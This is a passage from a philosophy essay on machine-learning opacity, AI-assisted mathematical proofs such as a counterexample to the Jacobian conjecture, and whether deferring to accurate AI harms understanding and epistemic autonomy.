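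This can happen even when the predictions are accurate, as in a case Sullivan discusses in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, her reply to other critics. A neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death put those with asthma in the low-risk group. They were at lower risk, but only because of how hospitals already treated them. A doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have misunderstood a correct prediction, and might have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

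Sullivan could count this as a problem with the link, since the data didn't represent what the doctors wanted to know. Räz and Beisbart anticipate that answer and argue that finding out which features a network uses is finding out how it works, so understanding the model better can't be neatly separated from improving the link.

Suppose the melanoma network had been responding to ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Researchers could discover this by testing it on photographs without the marks, without interpreting its weights. That supports Sullivan's view that the important checks are external. But the researchers would still have learned something about how the model works, and they couldn't have trusted the link without knowing it. In her later reply, Sullivan accepts that knowing which features matter can help reduce link uncertainty, and says the question is which aspects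 of a model people need to know about in a given case. This is more defensible than the claim that people already know enough, and it leaves Räz and Beisbart much less to dispute.

### Patterns without mechanisms

Shech and Tamir (2023), the critics she was answering, had argued in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* that only some hidden details can matter. For example, the way the lines on a map connect may matter to a traveller, but the colour of the ink never does. They also suggested that examining a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the phenomenon being modelled. On their view, networks help us understand how features in the data are related, and it is a mistake to expect them to explain causes as well.

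Sullivan replies that whether a detail matters depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the programming language matters if the question is why a system crashes. She also thinks scientists study relationships in data to understand the world. A model can lead them to an explanation without being the explanation itself, and that explanation gives them understanding once outside evidence supports it.

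In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Sara Pernille Jensen (2026) doubts that "link uncertainty" is the right name for what is missing. Sullivan, in another paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, likens machine learning models to highly idealised toy models such as Schelling's. Jensen argues that they are more like phenomenological models, which describe patterns in observations without giving the mechanism behind them. For example, a table of high tides compiled from decades of harbour records can be accurate even if its compilers know nothing about the moon's gravity. Jensen says that users of such models face "mechanism uncertainty", meaning that they have good evidence that the pattern exists but don't know what causes it.

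This seems to describe Deep Patient better. Schelling could have invented his rule without visiting a city, whereas Deep Patient learned from hundreds of thousands of real patients. We can be confident that its patterns are connected to the world in some way and still not know how. Jensen's term also suits an AI we assume is accurate. More evidence of its accuracy would give doctors better reason to rely on its predictions, but wouldn't help them understand why a patient fell ill.

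Sullivan considers the worry that once researchers discover the mechanism, the outside evidence provides all the understanding and the network has nothing left to explain. She answers that Schelling's model still explains segregation after researchers have the outside evidence, and that even if models are only temporary tools, people can use them without knowing more about how they work.

The answer is convincing for Schelling's model. Surveys can establish that people have mild preferences about their neighbours, but we need the model to show that such preferences can produce a segregated city. Anyone can follow how this happens by moving the coins. Deep Patient makes no comparable contribution. If a clinical study prompted by its predictions revealed how one condition leads to another, the network would deserve credit for the discovery, but doctors could explain the illness from the study's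 findings without mentioning the network.

Sullivan doesn't apply her account to chatbots, so what follows extends it. A chatbot can put an explanation into words, which the user can examine without looking inside the network. The boy who hears about loose connections and hot timber doesn't need to know how the AI produced the sentence. In this respect, opacity matters less for a chatbot than for a model that gives only a number. But an explanation's fluency isn't evidence that it's true. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, warns that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same data, so neither good predictions nor a coherent story shows that a model has found the right one. Even if the explanation is correct, a scientist still has to work through it.

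### A counterexample anyone can check

Sullivan leaves the case of mathematics open, noting that a model of mathematical relationships may need something other than empirical evidence to connect it to its subject. In 2026 AI systems solved many long-standing mathematical problems, often with proofs that programs such as Lean could check step by step. One of these proofs settled a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had understood it, but that he hadn't yet understood it himself. His position was much like the boy's, though he was far better equipped to come to understand the proof.

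The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points that are close enough together can land in the same place. The conjecture was that such a map must be reversible, so that no two points *anywhere* land in the same place. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it the same day with the proof checker Isabelle.

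Checking the counterexample by hand takes only a short calculation. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Someone who does the calculation knows that the conjecture is false without deferring to anyone, but may have no idea why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the counterexample in this form looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have had more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, but they all cancel.

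Other mathematicians had already begun to explain the map geometrically, and Tao wrote out his own version, which relied on as few unexplained coincidences as possible. He built the map from the multiplication of polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic is the product of three linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied together to make the quadratic, so there are three ways to make the same cubic, much as 30 is 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. The map can therefore send three different points to the same place.

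Tao then had to explain why points close together never give the same cubic. He used only pairs in which the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, and fixed their scale. A tiny change to such a pair moves the roots only slightly, so it's still clear which root belongs to the linear polynomial, and the cubic is enough to recover the pair. If the two polynomials could share a root, a tiny change might produce two almost equal roots that could be swapped without changing the cubic. Someone who has followed the explanation can work out what would happen in that case, but the formula alone doesn't help with such what-if questions.

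These pairs form a four-dimensional space, so Tao took a three-dimensional slice of it. He needed one that a polynomial change of coordinates could turn into ordinary three-dimensional space (with complex numbers as coordinates). There are essentially three types of slice, and only one works. Tao used it to recover the AI's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable. He proved by calculation that this type works, but wrote of this step, "I do not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle".

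Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations, but he didn't have to look inside any AI model to understand the counterexample. To that extent the case favours Sullivan. However, the result was already certain, and mathematicians still had to find out why it was true. This doesn't refute Sullivan, who makes no claim about mathematics, but it does suggest that an account covering such cases would need more than a secure link between the AI's answer and the facts.

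## Does losing understanding harm autonomy when the beliefs are true?

Most people will never follow Tao's explanation, and nobody would blame them for taking it from mathematicians, or from an AI, that the Jacobian conjecture is false. But a person who formed all her opinions this way would seem to be missing something, even if they were all true. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) turns this thought into a puzzle. Anyone who wants true beliefs should get them by the most reliable route, which for almost any question means asking someone who knows more. In one of Matheson's examples, Luna learns the molecular formula of caffeine from her friend Cora, a chemist. If Luna tried to work it out from her own measurements, she would probably get it wrong. Why, then, should a novice think through anything that she could ask an expert? Accurate AI makes the puzzle harder, because it gives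 people something like an expert on nearly every subject.

Matheson distinguishes between choosing one's questions and judging the answers, and his puzzle is about judging the answers. Luna decided for herself to look into caffeine, and taking Cora's word for the formula doesn't change that. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, under which an autonomous person decides on the basis of reasons she has, appreciates their significance, and could explain how they bear on her judgement if someone asked. A teacher, a book or an AI may supply those reasons, as long as she weighs them herself.

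On this definition, the worry about AI becomes a short argument:

1. A person is autonomous about a question only if she judges the answer by reasons that she has and appreciates.
2. A person who merely defers to an AI does not have such reasons.
3. So mere deference makes her less autonomous about that question, even if what she believes is true.

The argument depends on what counts as a reason. A sensible user does have reasons for believing an AI, such as its long record of correct answers. But Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, points out that reasons like this don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. When a layman learns that a cancer researcher has evidence against the drug laetrile, the case against laetrile gets no stronger. He has evidence only that the researcher knows what she is talking about. If reasons for trusting a source count, premise 2 is false of anyone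 who defers sensibly. If only reasons that bear directly on the question count, premise 2 is true, but premise 1 is harder to accept, because it implies that a patient who carefully chooses her doctor and then accepts the diagnosis is not autonomous in her belief about what is wrong with her.

A defender can reply that the patient used her own judgement to choose the doctor and gave it up when she accepted the diagnosis. That seems right, but it shows only that she handed over one judgement, not that doing so harmed her. Her lack of understanding may be a loss in itself, but if it were the only loss, calling it a loss of autonomy would add nothing.

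### When new evidence arrives

Matheson thinks that people who merely defer are also badly placed to deal with defeaters, which are new pieces of information that remove or weaken the justification for a belief. For example, Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so, based on a series of studies. Bill then hears that researchers have found serious flaws in certain studies. These are the studies his source relied on, but he doesn't know that, so he can't tell whether the news matters. He would have the same problem if he read about a new study that favoured butter. It should make him more confident only if his source hadn't already taken it into account, and he wouldn't know whether it had.

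Suppose Bill's source is an accurate AI and butter really is healthier. If Bill asks whether the answer depended on the flawed studies, the AI will tell him, and will add that other evidence still supports the answer. Few human sources would remember where they had read the claim. A list of studies attached to the original answer would also have helped, since Bill could check it for the flawed studies without knowing anything about nutrition.

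Bill is still likely to miss a defeater that doesn't mention butter. If he reads that people report their own diets very inaccurately, he has no reason to connect this with his belief, whereas someone who knew that the butter studies relied on questionnaires would see the connection. But if the AI is accurate, his belief is still true even when he misses the defeater. The greater danger is that he takes an alarming headline too seriously and gives up a true belief, like Plato's traveller who turns back when the road bends. Asking the AI again would prevent this too, so the harm is real but fairly small as long as Bill can ask and thinks to do so.

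### Answering for a belief

The last part of Goldberg's definition, being able to explain one's reasons, matters more for some people than for others. Another of Matheson's characters, Stan, hears on sports radio that Wayne Gretzky has so many assists that he would still be the National Hockey League's all-time leading points scorer if he had never scored a goal. If a friend asks how Stan knows, "I heard it on the radio" is a good answer, since nobody expects him to go through the records of every game.

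A councillor might vote against building houses beside a river because an accurate AI predicts that they would flood. If a resident asks why this site would flood when the one next to it never has, or whether a drainage channel would help, the councillor can only say that the AI is reliable. That may be an excellent reason to believe the prediction, but it doesn't let her take part in an argument about her own decision. The AI could answer the resident directly, but the residents didn't elect it, and they may reasonably expect the person who votes on their behalf to have reasons she can discuss.

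Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks people must either grasp the basis of a claim or check that its source is reliable, but only within their own domains of competence. A doctor therefore has to understand more about a diagnosis than her patient does. On this view, when someone can't give reasons for a belief, much of the harm falls on the people who depend on them.

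### Being told what is right

Moral questions may be different. Many people would happily ask a friend whether animals can suffer, but would find it odd to ask her whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt her answer. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) summarises an explanation that Hills first developed in 2009. She says that morally worthy action is right action done for the right reasons. Kant described two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought that only the first deserved moral credit. Hills adds a third, who gives the correct change only because someone has told him it is right. He means well and does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right.

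Suppose there are moral truths and an AI reports them accurately. A shopkeeper asks it whether he should give a small child the correct change, and does as it says. On Hills's view his action is right but not morally worthy, because the fact that he would otherwise be cheating the child plays no part in his decision.

Julia Markovits objects that people can act for the right reasons on someone else's word. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, that gives the patient a good reason to take it, and the patient acts on that reason. Hills answers that the doctor is responding to how well the medicine works, and the patient only to what the doctor said. That is true, but nobody thinks less of the patient for it, so Hills needs to explain why morality should be different. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), she doubts that autonomy, an obvious candidate, can explain the difference,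 because it is unclear why people should form moral beliefs autonomously when they needn't form other beliefs that way. She relies instead on an ideal of virtue, on which a good person is directly sensitive to moral reasons.

Paulina Sliwa thinks there is nothing wrong with moral deference. In some of the standard examples, a person has to ask about something very basic, and we are troubled by his ignorance rather than his deference. This explains the shopkeeper case well, but it explains less about hard cases. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. She asks the AI, which correctly tells her that she should, and she does. Her ignorance wasn't shameful, and she was probably right to follow the advice. But if she doesn't see why it was right, she can't explain it to her father or her brother, and she may not notice when her father's condition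 changes enough to alter the answer.

Hills herself allows a good deal of moral deference. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. People like Peter do better to trust others than to rely on their own judgement. Hills concludes that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. The harm from moral deference is the most plausible of the three, because we judge people partly by their reasons for acting, and more accurate advice can't change those reasons. But it is a moral shortcoming, and not clearly a loss of autonomy.

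### Does reliability discourage understanding?

These harms would matter less if people deferred only occasionally, but Hila argues that they will defer more and more because reliable AI "disincentivizes comprehension and understanding". A student who can always get the right answer from AI has less to gain from mastering the subject, and may lose the habit of learning.

This depends on the empirical premise that people who can count on correct answers will make less effort to understand them. Hila argues for this premise but doesn't test it, and he often discusses what follows *if* access to AI erodes the incentive to learn. The experiments on AI summaries offer some support, since people who read the summaries made less effort. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) cite another experiment, in which people who used AI while learning a new programming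 library later understood it less well and were worse at debugging. We can't tell from these results what happens over years, or to people who are curious about a subject for its own sake.

Hila also describes how the problem might correct itself. He thinks language models pass on knowledge that humans have already justified, so if people stopped reasoning, the supply of knowledge would stop growing and they would have an incentive to start again. But AI systems have since proved theorems that no human had proved. If these systems stay accurate without human help, this incentive may never appear.

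### The case for deferring

Hardwig argues that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. He believes that relativity is correct, but after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" he doubts that he could ever follow the evidence, however long he tried. With work he could become independent of some experts, but if he tried to do without all of them, he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman may raise objections, but he has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. He can check up on the expert only by asking other experts, so he still depends on experts.

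Deference also leaves people time to think about other things. Luna can study how caffeine affects the body because she isn't weighing samples to find its formula. She is less autonomous about the formula, but she can be more autonomous about a question she cares about. So even if mere deference reduces a person's autonomy about one question, that doesn't mean it reduces their autonomy overall.

Matheson accepts nearly all of this. He objects only to *mere* deference. A novice can adopt the expert's answer and then try to work out why it is correct, or think first and ask afterwards. Trying to understand can be worthwhile even when it fails. His character Carl reads many books on climate change, can't follow the statistics, and goes on believing the scientists, but he comes away with a better grasp of the debate and of his own limits. Matheson also warns that insisting on seeing the evidence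 can wrong a speaker. A man who won't believe his partner has fed the dogs until he checks treats her as careless or dishonest. Checking an AI's reasoning presumably insults nobody, so this objection to thinking for oneself is weaker with AI than with people.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two policies for people who already have reasons of their own. Under "AI Preemptionism", the AI's output replaces those reasons, while under "Total Evidence" deference, the user weighs the output alongside them. The main argument for replacement is that if a source has a much better record than you do, mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate.

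Adding an AI's output to one's own reasons reduces accuracy only if one gives those reasons too much weight. Suppose an AI correctly answers 99% of a doctor's yes-or-no questions, the doctor alone would answer 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 304 times, and the AI will be right in about 297 of those cases. A doctor who follows her own opinion whenever they disagree will do far worse than one who always follows the AI. But a doctor who gives each opinion its proper weight will also follow the AI every time, and will just be slightly less confident when they disagree (about 98%) than when they agree (about 99.6%).

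Lange prefers the Total Evidence view. He thinks users should defer to the AI by default, but not if the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, if it shows signs of bias or repeated error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that it probably didn't consider. Most of these safeguards matter less if we assume the AI is accurate. Missing evidence can still matter, for example if a patient mentions a new medicine that isn't in the records the AI has read. The doctor can then give the AI this information and ask again, as Lange suggests.

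He also thinks his policy would stop experts from losing their skills, since they would have to stay alert for such problems. That is true only if they do stay alert, and a doctor who finds that the AI is right in 297 of 304 disagreements may soon stop. The policy also does little for a novice like the boy whose house burned down, who had no reasons of his own to add. Someone who lets the AI settle what she believes can still study why it is true, as Matheson recommends. Whether she does this matters more for her autonomy than which of Lange's policies she follows.

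### The child and the editor

In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) suggest that autonomy has several typical features, each of which comes in degrees: figuring things out oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. They reject the idea that a person either is or isn't autonomous. Their account avoids the difficulty over "reasons", because choosing a source well counts towards autonomy but is only part of it.

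Their example is Grammarly, a program that suggests writing corrections. Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses it as a nine-year-old, but her autonomy remains high when she uses it as a professional editor. Suppose the program changes "between you and I" to "between you and me". The child clicks to accept, while the editor knows the rule and would restore the original if it were a line of dialogue. Both receive the same correct suggestion, so the difference in autonomy comes from what each can do with it.

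Grammarly has not necessarily made the child less autonomous. Without it she would have written "between you and I" because she had heard other people say it, not because she had judged for herself. The program harms her autonomy if it keeps her from learning the rule she would otherwise have learned. The editor faces a different danger, which Bracker and van Woudenberg call "autonomy self-deception", keeping up the illusion of competence while becoming dependent. If she has accepted every suggestion for ten years, she may no longer be able to do the work she thinks she is supervising.

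### When no human understands

In all these cases, someone else could understand what the person who defers does not. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined over two million pictures to find 47 of the events it was looking for, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knower is the whole community. But each part of the work had someone who could explain it, whereas an AI might produce a correct result that nobody can explain.

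Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly without giving reasons. They think people should use its answers, but that science also aims at a shared human understanding of how and why the world works, which each generation passes on to the next. This doesn't require any one person to understand everything. When physicists could no longer derive the results behind their instruments, specialists and toolmakers still could. But an AI can take over a task without leaving any human who understands it.

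A natural reply is that reliability is enough. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that collaborative science depends on trust between people who can be held accountable, and that opaque AI creates a problem for this account. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, answers that scientists can rely on a system like AlphaFold2 without trusting it, if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and shown that it is reliable for the purpose. Heidari and Mohseni respond that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but not for understanding. Both sides can be right, since Ortmann defends relying on the system and doesn't claim that scientists understand the proteins any better.

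Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why understanding matters to a society that already has the knowledge. Understanding is valuable in itself, it allows people to notice and correct failures, and a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on. They concede that the need to correct failures would matter less if people could confirm that AI was reliable and shared their aims. The argument from self-government doesn't depend on errors in the same way, but it may prove less than they want. Citizens can decide whether to fund a vaccine if they know what it does, what it costs and whom it might harm, even if nobody knows how it works. Doctors likewise used general anaesthesia for over a century without a full explanation of it. Heidari and Mohseni would allow people to rely on such findings, provided that scientists label them "verified" rather than "understood" and give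 priority to explaining those whose failure would do the most harm.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in about seventeen million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that support Lean certified the proof. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) ask what mathematicians had gained at that moment. Mathematicians could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem but, as with the Jacobian counterexample, they could not yet explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter or where else those ideas might lead.

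Hadari and Koberda distinguish this kind of understanding from "making sense", in which mathematicians fit new results into the rest of their subject and sometimes reorganise it, and from "figuring out", in which someone finds the concepts that make a problem approachable. Understanding an AI's proof afterwards doesn't replace figuring out. They argue that people should keep human mathematical traditions alive for later generations even if mathematics no longer needs humans to advance. Otherwise, people who wanted to take part might find nobody who could teach them. An AI that explains well might teach people instead, as long as some still wanted to learn. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with such an AI's help.
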